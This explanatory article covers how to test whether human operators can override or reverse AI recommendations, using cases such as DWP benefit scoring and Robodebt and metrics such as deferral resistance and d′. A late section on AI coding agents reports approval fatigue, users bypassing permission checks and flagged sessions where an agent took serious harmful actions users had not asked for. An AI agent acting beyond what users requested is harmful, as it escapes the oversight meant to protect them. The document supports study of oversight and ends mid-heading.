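# Testing whether people can override or reverse an AI recommendation

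## What it means to override an AI recommendation

Many organisations, including some welfare offices, hospitals, lenders, employers and police forces, use AI systems that recommend a score, a diagnosis or a decision. A person, called the operator here, sees the recommendation and then makes or confirms the decision. The usual reassurance is that the operator can step in when the system gets something wrong. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. There are several ways to test whether operators can do this in practice and whether they do it on the right occasions.

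### A benefit claim with a score attached

People who claim Universal Credit, the main British benefit for those of working age, can ask for an advance on their first payment, and some of these requests are fraudulent. Since around 2022, according to the legal magazine Counsel, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model, trained on past fraudulent claims, to give each claimant a risk score. Requests with scores above a threshold go to a member of staff. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's public record of the tool, that employee reviews all the available information and approves or declines the request. The department describes this human decision as the "ultimate safeguard".

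To protect the employee's judgement, DWP leaves the risk rating out of the referral and mixes control-group cases in with the high-risk ones, so the employee cannot tell from a referral alone whether the model rated the case a high fraud risk.

In an office that takes neither precaution, a reviewer might see a claim marked "high risk" with a proposal to decline it. The reviewer opens the file and begins to think that the claimant is honest. That doubt can help the claimant only if the answers to three separate questions are all yes.

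An override should change the outcome. If a reviewer clicks "approve", the money should reach the claimant. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the person's input by default. Another example would be an approval that a later batch process turns back into a decline.

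Being able to override an AI recommendation includes being allowed to do so without penalty. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories with different levels of support, and advisers had the formal authority to change the category. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), recounts that the advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Much milder penalties can also deter overrides. Sterz and colleagues point out that an operator who must file a report after every override, and who doubts that the explanation will sound convincing, may let the output stand. The operator may also worry about how an override will look if the recommendation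 later proves correct. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes the design principle that overriding should not harm the careers of staff whose managers judge them by the number of cases they finish.

Whether a reviewer can tell when to override a recommendation depends partly on the reviewer and partly on the kind of mistakes the system makes. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) separates systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person might learn to spot, from random errors. Overriding case by case makes sense only if the reviewer can detect at least some of the errors. If every error is random and undetectable, the best policy is to follow the system always or never, depending on whether it or the reviewer is more accurate on average.

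A yes to one of these questions is weak evidence of a yes to the others. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a system matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they had, in theory, both the power and the understanding to override, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. Testing only whether the override control worked would have missed this problem.

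### Terms

In the AI Act, to disregard a recommendation is to decide without it, as when a reviewer ignores the score and works from the file. To override it is to replace it with another decision, as when the screen proposes "decline" and the reviewer approves. To reverse is to undo a decision or action that has already taken effect. Disregarding may leave no trace in the records, because a reviewer who ignores the score can still arrive at the same answer. Reversing comes after the harm has begun. A claimant whose advance the office wrongly declined has already gone without the money, even though, as DWP notes of its own scheme, a declined claimant may make a further request and does not automatically lose the underlying claim.

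Automation bias is the tendency to follow or rely on an automated output without checking it enough. Sterz and colleagues write that it is especially likely when a system works well, because it is then rational for people to attend to other tasks. After a long run without bad consequences, the habit can become what the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

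Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. Nakrani traces the distinction to studies by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues of cockpits and other decision-support settings. An error of commission means following wrong advice even though other information contradicts it, as when a benefits reviewer declines an honest claimant because the score is high. An error of omission means missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as a fraudulent claim with a low score. If only high-scoring claims reach reviewers, they cannot catch such a claim. Likewise, a test that uses only flagged cases cannot measure errors of omission.

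*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe what a person did in a given case, whatever the cause, and neither refers to trust, which is an attitude. Schemmer and colleagues observe that someone may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option available.

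Deferral resistance is the share of wrong recommendations that an operator rejects. The term is a working label and is not established in the research literature. An operator who rejects everything scores perfectly, so the figure means little without the share of right recommendations that the same operator rejects.

The published terms closest to "override" are appropriate reliance and self-reliance. Raees and Papangelis, following Schemmer and colleagues, define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Self-reliance is a narrower term, which Schemmer and colleagues use for cases where a person first decides alone, then sees advice that disagrees, and keeps the original decision. The self-reliance is correct if that decision was right and the advice was wrong.

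The two ways of counting differ when a reviewer would have declined an honest claimant anyway, the system wrongly proposes "decline", and the reviewer declines. Under the older way, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, this is over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues leave the case out because the system only confirmed what the person already thought. Researchers have not settled on either view. Of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the traditional view, ten used the newer one, and two used a third approach that concentrates on whether the technology's influence helps or harms the final decision. Deferral resistance follows the traditional count and has the same weakness, because an operator can fail to reject wrong advice through lack of skill, without deferring to the system.

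### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues assume that human oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and derive four conditions that must hold for a person to do that.

- **Causal power:** the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. How much power is enough varies. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider.
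- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. The knowledge need not be perfect.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose any of the available courses of action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admission system and deliberately overwrites high rankings for people of colour. Such a person can have all the power, knowledge and self-control in the world.

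On Sterz and colleagues' account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, and oversight is effective when the overseer is morally responsible and also has fitting intentions. All of these come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting.

Two of the three questions from the benefits office fit this scheme easily. Whether the function works concerns causal power, and whether the reviewer can tell when to use it concerns epistemic access. The question about penalties is harder to place. A reviewer who fears for a promotion still has a working button, and Sterz and colleagues say that an unattractive option is still a real one. They treat the reluctance to write an override report mainly as a problem of intentions. The EDPS, which borrows the four conditions, restates self-control as "agency" and says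 that operators have it only if they do not fear consequences from their employer. The EDPS version seems more useful for testing because it points testers to targets and managers. If fear counts as a fault in the operator's intentions, the natural remedy is to look for better operators, even though they would face the same targets.

### Why a person in the process is not evidence of independence

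A decision is independent, in the relevant sense, if the operator's own judgement of the case could have changed it. Suppose the records show that the system proposed to decline and the reviewer declined. The reviewer may have read the file and reached the same conclusion, been inclined to approve until they saw the score, or never opened the file. The log entry is the same in each case. Schemmer and colleagues point out that, in general, we can't tell whether advice persuaded someone or merely matched their view without knowing what they would have decided alone. They consider the difference ethically important when the outcome is wrong. It also matters in practice, because a persuaded reviewer and an unskilled one need different help.

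The recommendation can also shape the judgement that is supposed to check it. Sterz and colleagues call this anchoring, where someone who sees a high risk score selectively notices information that fits it. Before the score appears, the system has also determined which data count and drawn inferences from them, so the reviewer sees a case that is already partly interpreted. The EDPS uses the term "quasi-automation", from a 2019 paper by Wagner, for arrangements in which people formally decide under this sort of influence. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that the process is automated and design their safeguards accordingly.

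Having a person review an AI's recommendations can reassure other people. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, imagines a hospital where doctors review treatment plans from a tool named DocBot. Patients may trust the plans more because a doctor approved them, even though the approval has not made any diagnosis more accurate. They may also expect to be able to argue with the doctor, who may have no authority to change anything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

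Disagreement with the AI also does not prove that a person is exercising meaningful oversight. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed oversight jobs may overwrite outputs to feel needed. A reviewer who overturned one in ten recommendations at random would have a record of regular overrides without protecting anyone.

### What each kind of test can reach

The simplest check tests only the override function: a tester enters an override and follows it through to the payment. This establishes causal power but nothing about the person. Override records also show that operators have used the function under ordinary working conditions. They provide very little evidence about epistemic access, because an override rate doesn't distinguish rejections of right recommendations from rejections of wrong ones.

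Some researchers plant errors in an AI's advice and count how many the participants reject. These experiments mainly test epistemic access, meaning whether participants know enough to recognize bad advice. The researchers ensure that participants can reject the advice, and participants usually have no manager to fear, so the results carry over poorly to workplaces where overriding is unwelcome.

Calibration injection applies the idea to real work. An organisation places a case with a known correct answer among an operator's ordinary cases, often one in which the AI recommendation is wrong, and records the response. Airport security uses a similar method called threat image projection, in which software inserts fictional threat items into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells the screener at once whether they caught the item. Because the operator is at their own desk with their usual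 targets, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions all affect the result, but a missed case does not reveal which of them was lacking. A caught case does not prove causal power either, because the organisation has to stop an invented claim before paying it and so never finds out whether the override would have taken effect. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* recommends checks of this kind and cautions that reviewers may behave differently if they know about them.

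In a withholding test, the organisation hides the recommendation in some cases, ideally chosen at random, and compares operators' decisions in those cases with the ones they make when they can see it. The difference directly measures how much the recommendation influences operators, which override records cannot show. The test also bears on epistemic access, because it reveals whether operators form their own view and keep it after seeing the score. It can be run without knowing the correct answers, but then it cannot show whether the recommendation improved the decisions. DWP's practice looks similar but has a different use, because its employees never see the rating and so there are no decisions made with it to compare.

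In a withdrawal test, people who have worked with the AI for a period do the same task without it. The tester measures their performance to learn whether they still have the skill to judge a case alone. That skill is part of epistemic access, and it can fade even when the override function, the rules and the operator's good intentions stay the same.

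## How resistance to wrong advice is calculated

Suppose a lender's staff rejected 8% of the AI's recommendations last year. Whether that is good or bad depends on which ones they rejected.

### The four outcomes

In each case the recommendation was right or wrong, and the operator accepted or rejected it. The names in the table below come from signal detection theory, a method from psychology for measuring how well people notice something in uncertain evidence, which here is an error by the AI.

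| | Recommendation wrong | Recommendation right |
|---|---|---|
| Operator rejects it | hit | false alarm |
| Operator accepts it | miss | correct acceptance |

Textbooks call the bottom right cell a "correct rejection", because the person rejects the idea that a signal is present. That name would be confusing here, since the operator accepts the recommendation.

The counts in the four cells give the override rate, deferral resistance and the false rejection rate, which is the share of right recommendations that the operator rejects:

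$$\text{override rate}=\frac{\text{hits}+\text{false alarms}}{\text{all cases}}$$

$$\text{deferral resistance}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}$$

$$\text{false rejection rate}=\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{false alarms}+\text{correct acceptances}}$$

If $e$ is the share of recommendations that are wrong, then

$$\text{override rate}=e\times\text{deferral resistance}+(1-e)\times\text{false rejection rate}.$$

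An organisation cannot calculate deferral resistance from its override rate and its AI's error rate alone, because it also needs to know how many of the overridden recommendations were wrong. With an override rate of 8% and an error rate of 10%, deferral resistance could be anywhere from zero, if staff override only right recommendations, to 80%, if they override only wrong ones.

A falling override rate is also hard to interpret. Suppose an operator always rejects 60% of wrong recommendations and 2.2% of right ones. If the vendor cuts the AI's error rate from 10% to 2%, the operator's override rate drops from 8% to 3.4%. The operator's behaviour has not changed, but a manager might mistake the drop for growing automation bias.

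### Two operators with the same override rate

An AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Operators A and B each work through all 1,000, and each overrides 80 recommendations.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 60 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 20 of 900 | 72 of 900 |
| Override rate | 8% | 8% |
| Deferral resistance | 60% | 8% |
| False rejection rate | 2.2% | 8% |

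B rejects right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, as we would expect from someone who chose 80 cases at random. Wrong recommendations make up only 10% of B's overrides, the same as the AI's overall error rate, but 75% of A's.

If each case has only two possible answers, such as approve and decline, rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. Someone who accepted every recommendation would get 900 cases right. A gets 940 right and B gets 836, so the lender would do better without B's overrides, even though B overrides as often as A.

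### Ability and willingness to reject

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024), Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue that effective oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors, and they propose using signal detection theory to study what helps or hinders this. The theory separates sensitivity (how well a person can detect errors) from response bias (how readily the person reports an error given the same apparent evidence).

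In the standard model, every case gives the operator some evidence that the recommendation is wrong. Wrong recommendations give more evidence on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap because some errors look plausible and some correct recommendations look odd. The operator rejects a recommendation when the evidence passes a personal threshold. Discrimination (d′) is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages.

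If the evidence in both groups follows bell curves of equal width, both quantities follow from two of the rates above. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas, which in this setting become

$$d'=z(\text{deferral resistance})-z(\text{false rejection rate})$$

$$c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{deferral resistance})+z(\text{false rejection rate})\right].$$

Here $z(p)$ converts a share $p$ into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 0.5 gives 0, larger shares give positive values, and smaller shares give negative ones.

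For operator A, $z(0.60)$ is 0.25 and $z(0.022)$ is −2.01, so d′ is about 2.3 and c is about 0.9. For operator B, both rates are 8% and both z values are −1.41, so d′ is zero and c is about 1.4.

A d′ score can be negative. *Signal Detection*, a teaching page on the theory, describes a man who claims to be deaf. In a hearing test, he reports a sound in half of the silent trials but in only a tenth of the trials with a sound, which gives a d′ of −1.28. A deaf person who guessed would score about zero, so his result suggests that he heard the sounds and denied it. Likewise, an operator with a clearly negative d′ is picking up a difference between right and wrong recommendations but interpreting it backwards.

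A positive c means that the operator needs a lot of evidence before rejecting a recommendation, which can be sensible. When only one recommendation in ten is wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, a person with A's d′ makes the fewest mistakes at a c of about 1.0, which is close to A's actual value of 0.9.

Separating the two quantities helps in choosing a remedy. Suppose A's manager starts requiring a written report after every override. A can still spot errors as well as before, so d′ stays at 2.3, but A now acts only on stronger evidence, so c rises to 1.4. A's deferral resistance would then fall from 60% to about 39%, and the false rejection rate from 2.2% to 0.6%. Training A to recognise errors would be the wrong response. Fear of penalties, which was hard to place among the four conditions for effective oversight, can be treated here as a change in the criterion.

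Shifts like this don't always show up in accuracy figures. Benk and Miller applied the formulas to performance on a word puzzle, counting a hit when a participant correctly detected a theme. They reported that AI recommendations lowered people's threshold for seeing a theme without significantly changing their overall accuracy.

Authors define a hit differently, so the sign of c needs checking in each paper. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which language models take the overseer's role, counts rejecting a flawed recommendation as a hit, which is also the definition used here. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, count accepting correct advice as a hit. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a positive c in their paper means a tendency to reject advice.

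A tester cannot confirm from a single pair of rates that the two bell curves have equal width. That would require several thresholds from the same operator, which the tester could get, for instance, by asking how confident the operator was in each decision. It seems safest to report d′ alongside the two rates used to calculate it.

#### When the error is unfairness

Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors, as well as inaccurate ones. To apply the theory to unfairness, a tester must choose a standard of fairness for sorting the cases into the table's two columns.

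A hiring tool might recommend equal shares of men and women for interview, and to do so rank one applicant below another who is slightly less qualified. The recommendation is fair if fairness means equal shares, but unfair if it means treating similar applicants alike. An operator who overrides it therefore scores a false alarm under the first definition and a hit under the second. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) identify this lack of a clear correct answer as an obstacle to testing oversight, since no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

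### What the operator thought before seeing the advice

Deferral resistance does not show how many of operator A's 40 misses were right answers A gave up and how many were mistakes A would have made anyway.

To separate the two, the tester has to record what the operator would decide before the recommendation appears. Schemmer and colleagues build two measures on this first judgement:

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{right first judgements kept against wrong advice}}{\text{all right first judgements that met wrong advice}}$$

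$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong first judgements corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first judgements that met right advice}}$$

Suppose the AI was wrong in 100 cases. If A's first judgement was right in 75 of them and A kept it in 60 of those 75, relative self-reliance is 80%, and A gave up 15 right answers because of the advice. If A's first judgement was right in only 60 of the 100 cases and A kept it every time, relative self-reliance is 100%, and all 40 misses come from a lack of skill.

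If operators rarely notice an error that they have just made themselves, then

$$\text{deferral resistance}\approx s\times\text{relative self-reliance},$$

where $s$ is the share of the AI's errors that the operator would have avoided alone. An organisation can therefore raise deferral resistance by improving its staff's own judgement or by helping them to hold on to it.

Schemmer and colleagues regard a perfect score of 1 on both of their measures as a theoretical goal, because nobody can recognise random errors. They do not name a passing score. They consider reliance appropriate when the person with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

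Berger and colleagues calculate d′ in a way that corresponds to these two measures. They assume people never change their minds when the AI agrees with them, so they count acceptances and rejections only where the first judgement and the advice differ. Across ten datasets, people accepted correct advice that contradicted them in 34% of cases and kept their own correct answer against wrong advice in 80%, which gives a d′ of about 0.4. This figure isn't comparable with A's 2.3, which covers all 1,000 cases, including the many easy ones where A and the AI would have agreed anyway.

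Experiments also often use two simpler measures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither measure shows whether the reliance was appropriate, because neither accounts for whether the advice was right.

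#### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, an operator can move part of the way towards the AI. Researchers measure this movement with the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate}-\text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a caseworker estimates a self-employed claimant's monthly earnings at £800, the AI proposes £1,200, and the caseworker settles on £900. The weight given to the advice is the £100 change in the caseworker's estimate divided by the £400 gap between the first estimate and the AI's figure, or 0.25. The weight is 0 if the caseworker ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it in full.

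*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains why the first estimate matters. A person whose final answer is close to the AI's may have moved a long way towards it, which gives a high weight, or may have started close to it, which gives a low weight.

According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of anchoring in computational pathology, a weight of 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate. That makes sense if the person and the AI are about equally accurate, but 0.5 would be too low if the AI were much better. The measure can also indicate how people rate the AI. In the model used by *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people weight each source by how precise they think it is, so a weight of 0.25 means the caseworker treats the AI's estimate as a third as precise as their own.

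The formula divides by zero when the AI's estimate equals the first one, and its results are unreliable when the two are close. If the caseworker had started at £1,190 and ended at £1,230, the weight would be 4, even though the AI's £1,200 had probably made little difference. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) deals with this by dropping every case where the first prediction was within 0.15 of the AI's.

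*Stuck on Suggestions* also presents a version that always stays between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the advice. This version can hide resistance. If a caseworker reacts to the £1,200 proposal by moving from £800 down to £700, the ordinary formula gives a weight of −0.25, which clearly shows movement away from the advice. The bounded version gives 0.17, which looks like mild agreement.

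#### Which measures need a first judgement

Researchers need a participant's first judgement to calculate weight of advice, the switch fraction, relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance. They don't need it for the override rate, the agreement fraction, deferral resistance, the false rejection rate, or d′ and c as calculated for A and B.

Of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recorded a first decision, made before the participant saw the AI's recommendation. In an ordinary office, the recommendation is often on the screen from the start, and asking for a first judgement changes the job. An operator who has already committed to an answer may defend it more firmly than one who read the file with the AI's score in view. Measures based on a first decision may therefore not apply where people see the recommendation from the start.

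### Measuring the pull by hiding the recommendation

A withholding test hides the AI's recommendation in some cases but still records it. Operators are not asked for a first judgement. If the tester picks the hidden cases at random, they are on average like the others, so operators' decisions in them are a fair guide to what operators would have decided in the other cases without the AI.

Suppose operators' decisions match the AI's recommendation in 92% of cases where they see it and 78% of cases where it is hidden. The pull of the recommendation is 92 − 78 = 14 percentage points. To calculate this, the tester needs the recommendations, the decisions and a record of which recommendations were hidden, but not the correct answers.

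The tester has to find out which recommendations were wrong to learn whether the pull was good or bad. Suppose that when the AI is wrong, people's decisions match its recommendation in 55% of cases where they see it and 20% of cases where it is hidden. The pull is then 55 − 20 = 35 percentage points. Deferral resistance is the share of cases where people see a wrong recommendation and decide differently, which is 100 − 55 = 45%.

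If each case has only two possible answers, the hidden cases also help to show how many misses the recommendation caused. Operators working alone make the same mistake as the AI in 20% of the hidden cases, so of the 55 misses in every 100 shown cases, about 20 would have happened anyway and 35 come from the recommendation. Operators would have avoided 80 of the 100 errors unaided but avoid only 45 after seeing the recommendation. If a wrong recommendation never helps anyone reach the right answer, they keep 45 of 80 right judgements, a relative self-reliance of 56%. This figure is an average. A recorded first judgement can identify the individual decisions that the AI changed, but a withholding test cannot.

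The recommendation may still be worth showing even if it pulls decisions 35 points towards wrong answers. Suppose that 10% of recommendations are wrong, as in the example of A and B. To produce the overall figures of 92% and 78%, decisions must match right recommendations in about 96% of shown cases and 84% of hidden ones. Overall accuracy is then 91% with the recommendation and 84% without it. The AI alone would score 90%, so these operators narrowly meet Schemmer and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance while accepting more than half of the AI's errors. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the errors affect people, which average accuracy does not measure.

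d′ depends on which cases are included. With the same figures, it is about 1.6 over all shown cases and about 0.8 over only those in which operators would have disagreed with the AI, as in Berger and colleagues' method.

### What each test can identify

The next table sorts the measures by whether the tester must know the correct answers.

| Test | Without known correct answers | Only with known correct answers |
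|---|---|---|
| Override records | Override rate | Deferral resistance, false rejection rate, d′, c |
| Experiment with deliberately wrong advice | Switch fraction and weight of advice, if participants judge first | Deferral resistance, false rejection rate, d′, c; relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance, if participants judge first |
| Calibration injection | Nothing about resistance to errors | Deferral resistance on the injected errors; false rejection rate, d′ and c, if some injected recommendations are right |
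| Withholding test | Overall pull | Pull where the AI is wrong, deferral resistance, effect on accuracy |
| Withdrawal test | Nothing about skill | Unaided accuracy and its change over time |

Override records are easy to collect, but the correct answers needed to interpret them are often missing, and may be missing more often for some recommendations than for others. For example, a lender can discover some of the AI's wrong approvals when borrowers fail to repay, but hardly any of its wrong refusals, because it never learns whether a declined applicant would have repaid.

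Experiments and calibration injection avoid this problem because the tester knows the answers in advance. But a tester who injects only wrong recommendations fills just one column of the four-cell table, and so cannot tell whether people checked the recommendations carefully or rejected them all.

A withdrawal test can measure $s$, the share of the AI's errors that operators would avoid alone, if it includes cases that the AI gets wrong. It cannot measure deference, because it contains no recommendations to accept or reject. In the withholding example $s$ was 80%. If operators' skills faded until $s$ was 60%, and they still kept 56% of their right judgements, deferral resistance would fall from 45% to 34% even though they were no more inclined to follow the AI.

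### How uncertain small tests are

An operator rejects 12 of 20 injected errors. The observed deferral resistance is 60%, but with another 20 errors the same person might well have rejected 9 or 15. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval, where $p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of cases and $k$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{k^2}{2n}\pm k\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{k^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{k^2}{n}}$$

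With $p=0.6$ and $n=20$, the interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so the operator could be missing most of the AI's errors or catching more than three-quarters of them. A colleague who rejected 16 of the 20 would have an interval from 58% to 92%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Even operator A's score of 60 out of 100 has an interval from 50% to 69%. Ranking individual operators requires longer tests, and the Spearman–Brown formula relates a test's length to its reliability.

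The uncertainty carries over to d′. Even if the tester knew that the operator's false rejection rate was exactly 2.2%, the result of 12 out of 20 would be consistent with a d′ anywhere between about 1.7 and 2.8.

If an operator catches every injected error, d′ cannot be calculated because $z(1)$ is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases, and does the same for false alarms. A score of 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%. With this correction, the d′ for a perfect score depends on the length of the test. An operator who makes no mistakes gets a d′ of about 4.0 with 20 wrong and 20 right recommendations, but only 2.8 with five of each, so comparing d′ across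 tests of different lengths can mislead.

Tests that withhold some recommendations usually have more cases, since every ordinary decision counts, but few of those cases involve wrong recommendations. In a test of 1,000 cases with half of the recommendations hidden, the overall pull of 14 points has a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 18. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, only about 50 shown and 50 hidden cases can be used to measure the pull towards errors. That pull is 35 points, with a 95% interval of about 17 to 53.

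All of these intervals account only for sampling error. They apply in practice only if the test cases resemble the AI's real errors. If the tester injects 20 glaring errors, such as a claimant whose recorded age is 190, an operator may reject all of them and still miss most of the plausible mistakes in real work.

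## Records of overrides in everyday use

Override records come from an operator's ordinary work, under the usual deadlines and managers. Any mistakes in the recommendations are the AI's own rather than invented ones, but the records seldom mark which recommendations were wrong.

### What organisations log

Compliance guides recommend keeping several kinds of record. The table gives the usual interpretation of each, and another explanation that could also account for the figures.

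| Record | Usual reading | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | A low rate means operators are not checking; a high rate means the AI performs badly | The AI is accurate; operators reject good advice |
| Review time | Very short reviews mean nobody read the case | The case was easy |
| Stated reasons | A specific reason shows that the operator found something the AI missed | Operators choose whichever reason the form accepts fastest |
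| Escalations to a senior colleague | Fewer escalations mean a better AI or more confident operators | Escalating has become a nuisance |
| Override rate by AI confidence | Operators who mostly override unconfident recommendations are paying attention | Operators follow the confidence score and never open the file |

Review times are most useful when they are too short for the operator to have read the file. If a file takes four minutes to read, an approval after three seconds proves that the operator did not read it. An operator who takes four minutes may still have been doing something else, so longer times are weak evidence of a real review. Kovrr, a risk-management vendor, advises checking review times together with the override rate, and regards very short reviews combined with very few overrides as the clearest sign that a control has stopped working.

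Some guides flag any review under 60 seconds, but a sensible minimum depends on the task. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, report that staff at a child-abuse hotline take 25 to 35 minutes on average to answer a call and write it up, so a one-minute rule would miss almost any lapse there. A programmer approving a one-line command may need only a few seconds.

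### Thresholds for the override rate

Some guides also give thresholds for the override rate. One suggests that a rate consistently below 2–5% may indicate automation bias, and that a rate above 20–30% may mean the AI is underperforming or that operators disagree with its logic. *Article 14 — The Human in the Loop*, an online guide to the AI Act's oversight rules, says a reviewer lacks meaningful control if they spend three seconds on a case, cannot see the basis for the recommendation, have not been trained in when to override, and override fewer than 2% of recommendations. It also calls the override rate "a diagnostic, not a compliance metric".

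No study seems to have tested whether operators inside these bands catch more errors than operators outside them. The bands look like rules of thumb, and they can give the wrong result. A perfect operator overrides as often as the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, that operator overrides 1% and is suspected of automation bias. If the AI is wrong in 35% of cases, the perfect operator exceeds the upper limit, which does correctly indicate a poor AI. Operator B, who rejected right and wrong recommendations equally often, stays inside the band at 8%.

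A low override rate becomes informative once the organisation knows the AI's error rate, because deferral resistance can be no higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. If the override rate is 1% and the error rate is 10%, operators caught at most a tenth of the errors. If the error rate is 0.5%, they could have caught all of them with the same override rate. The guide that gives the 2–5% and 20–30% figures also recommends setting the expected range from the system's documented accuracy, which is much better advice than the figures. This works only if the documented accuracy still holds for the cases operators see now.

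If operators override an AI less often as they grow familiar with it, Kovrr treats the decline as visible automation bias, but overrides would also decline if the AI improved.

Operators may also disagree with a recommendation but let it stand, and an override log cannot distinguish this from agreement. In the Polish job centres, where some managers forbade overrides, a low override rate would have reflected the managers' wishes as much as the advisers' opinions of the algorithm. An organisation could learn more by letting operators mark "I disagree" without having to override the recommendation or give a reason.

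### Approvals of AI agents' actions

Some of the most recent figures concern AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer and may ask the user's permission before acting. Each request is then a recommendation that the user, as operator, can approve or refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

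The contrast suggests that users are willing to refuse the agent when they engage with what it proposes. It doesn't show how carefully they read the permission requests, since most commands are probably harmless and a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, attributes careless approvals to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reported an earlier approval rate of 93% from Anthropic's data. The rise to 97% could be due to more fatigue, better commands or a different mix of users.

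Anthropic also ran an experiment that helps to interpret the high approval rate. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

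These results support the suspicion that many approvals are reflexive. But the testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the data to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. The fall from 17% to 5% may be partly because people who click quickly see more requests, so they make up a larger share of those who reach the later ones. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so nobody can calculate their d′.

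The 97% figure excludes actions for which the user has turned off permission requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. An organisation that counted only refused requests would miss users who had stopped reviewing altogether.

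Anthropic also looked at harm in real use, among sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison relies on a model's grading. Users also weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of work people do in each.

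Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that an approval request can make an agent look supervised when the conditions for supervision are missing. Users also need to know what the agent can do, see what it has done and be able to redirect it. The log of approvals does not show whether these conditions were met. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that developers commonly train models on human feedback, and warn of a loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. If that feedback includes reflexive approvals, a developer who mistakes them for considered judgements may do more damage than an auditor who makes the same mistake.

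### Recruiters who confirm automated rejections

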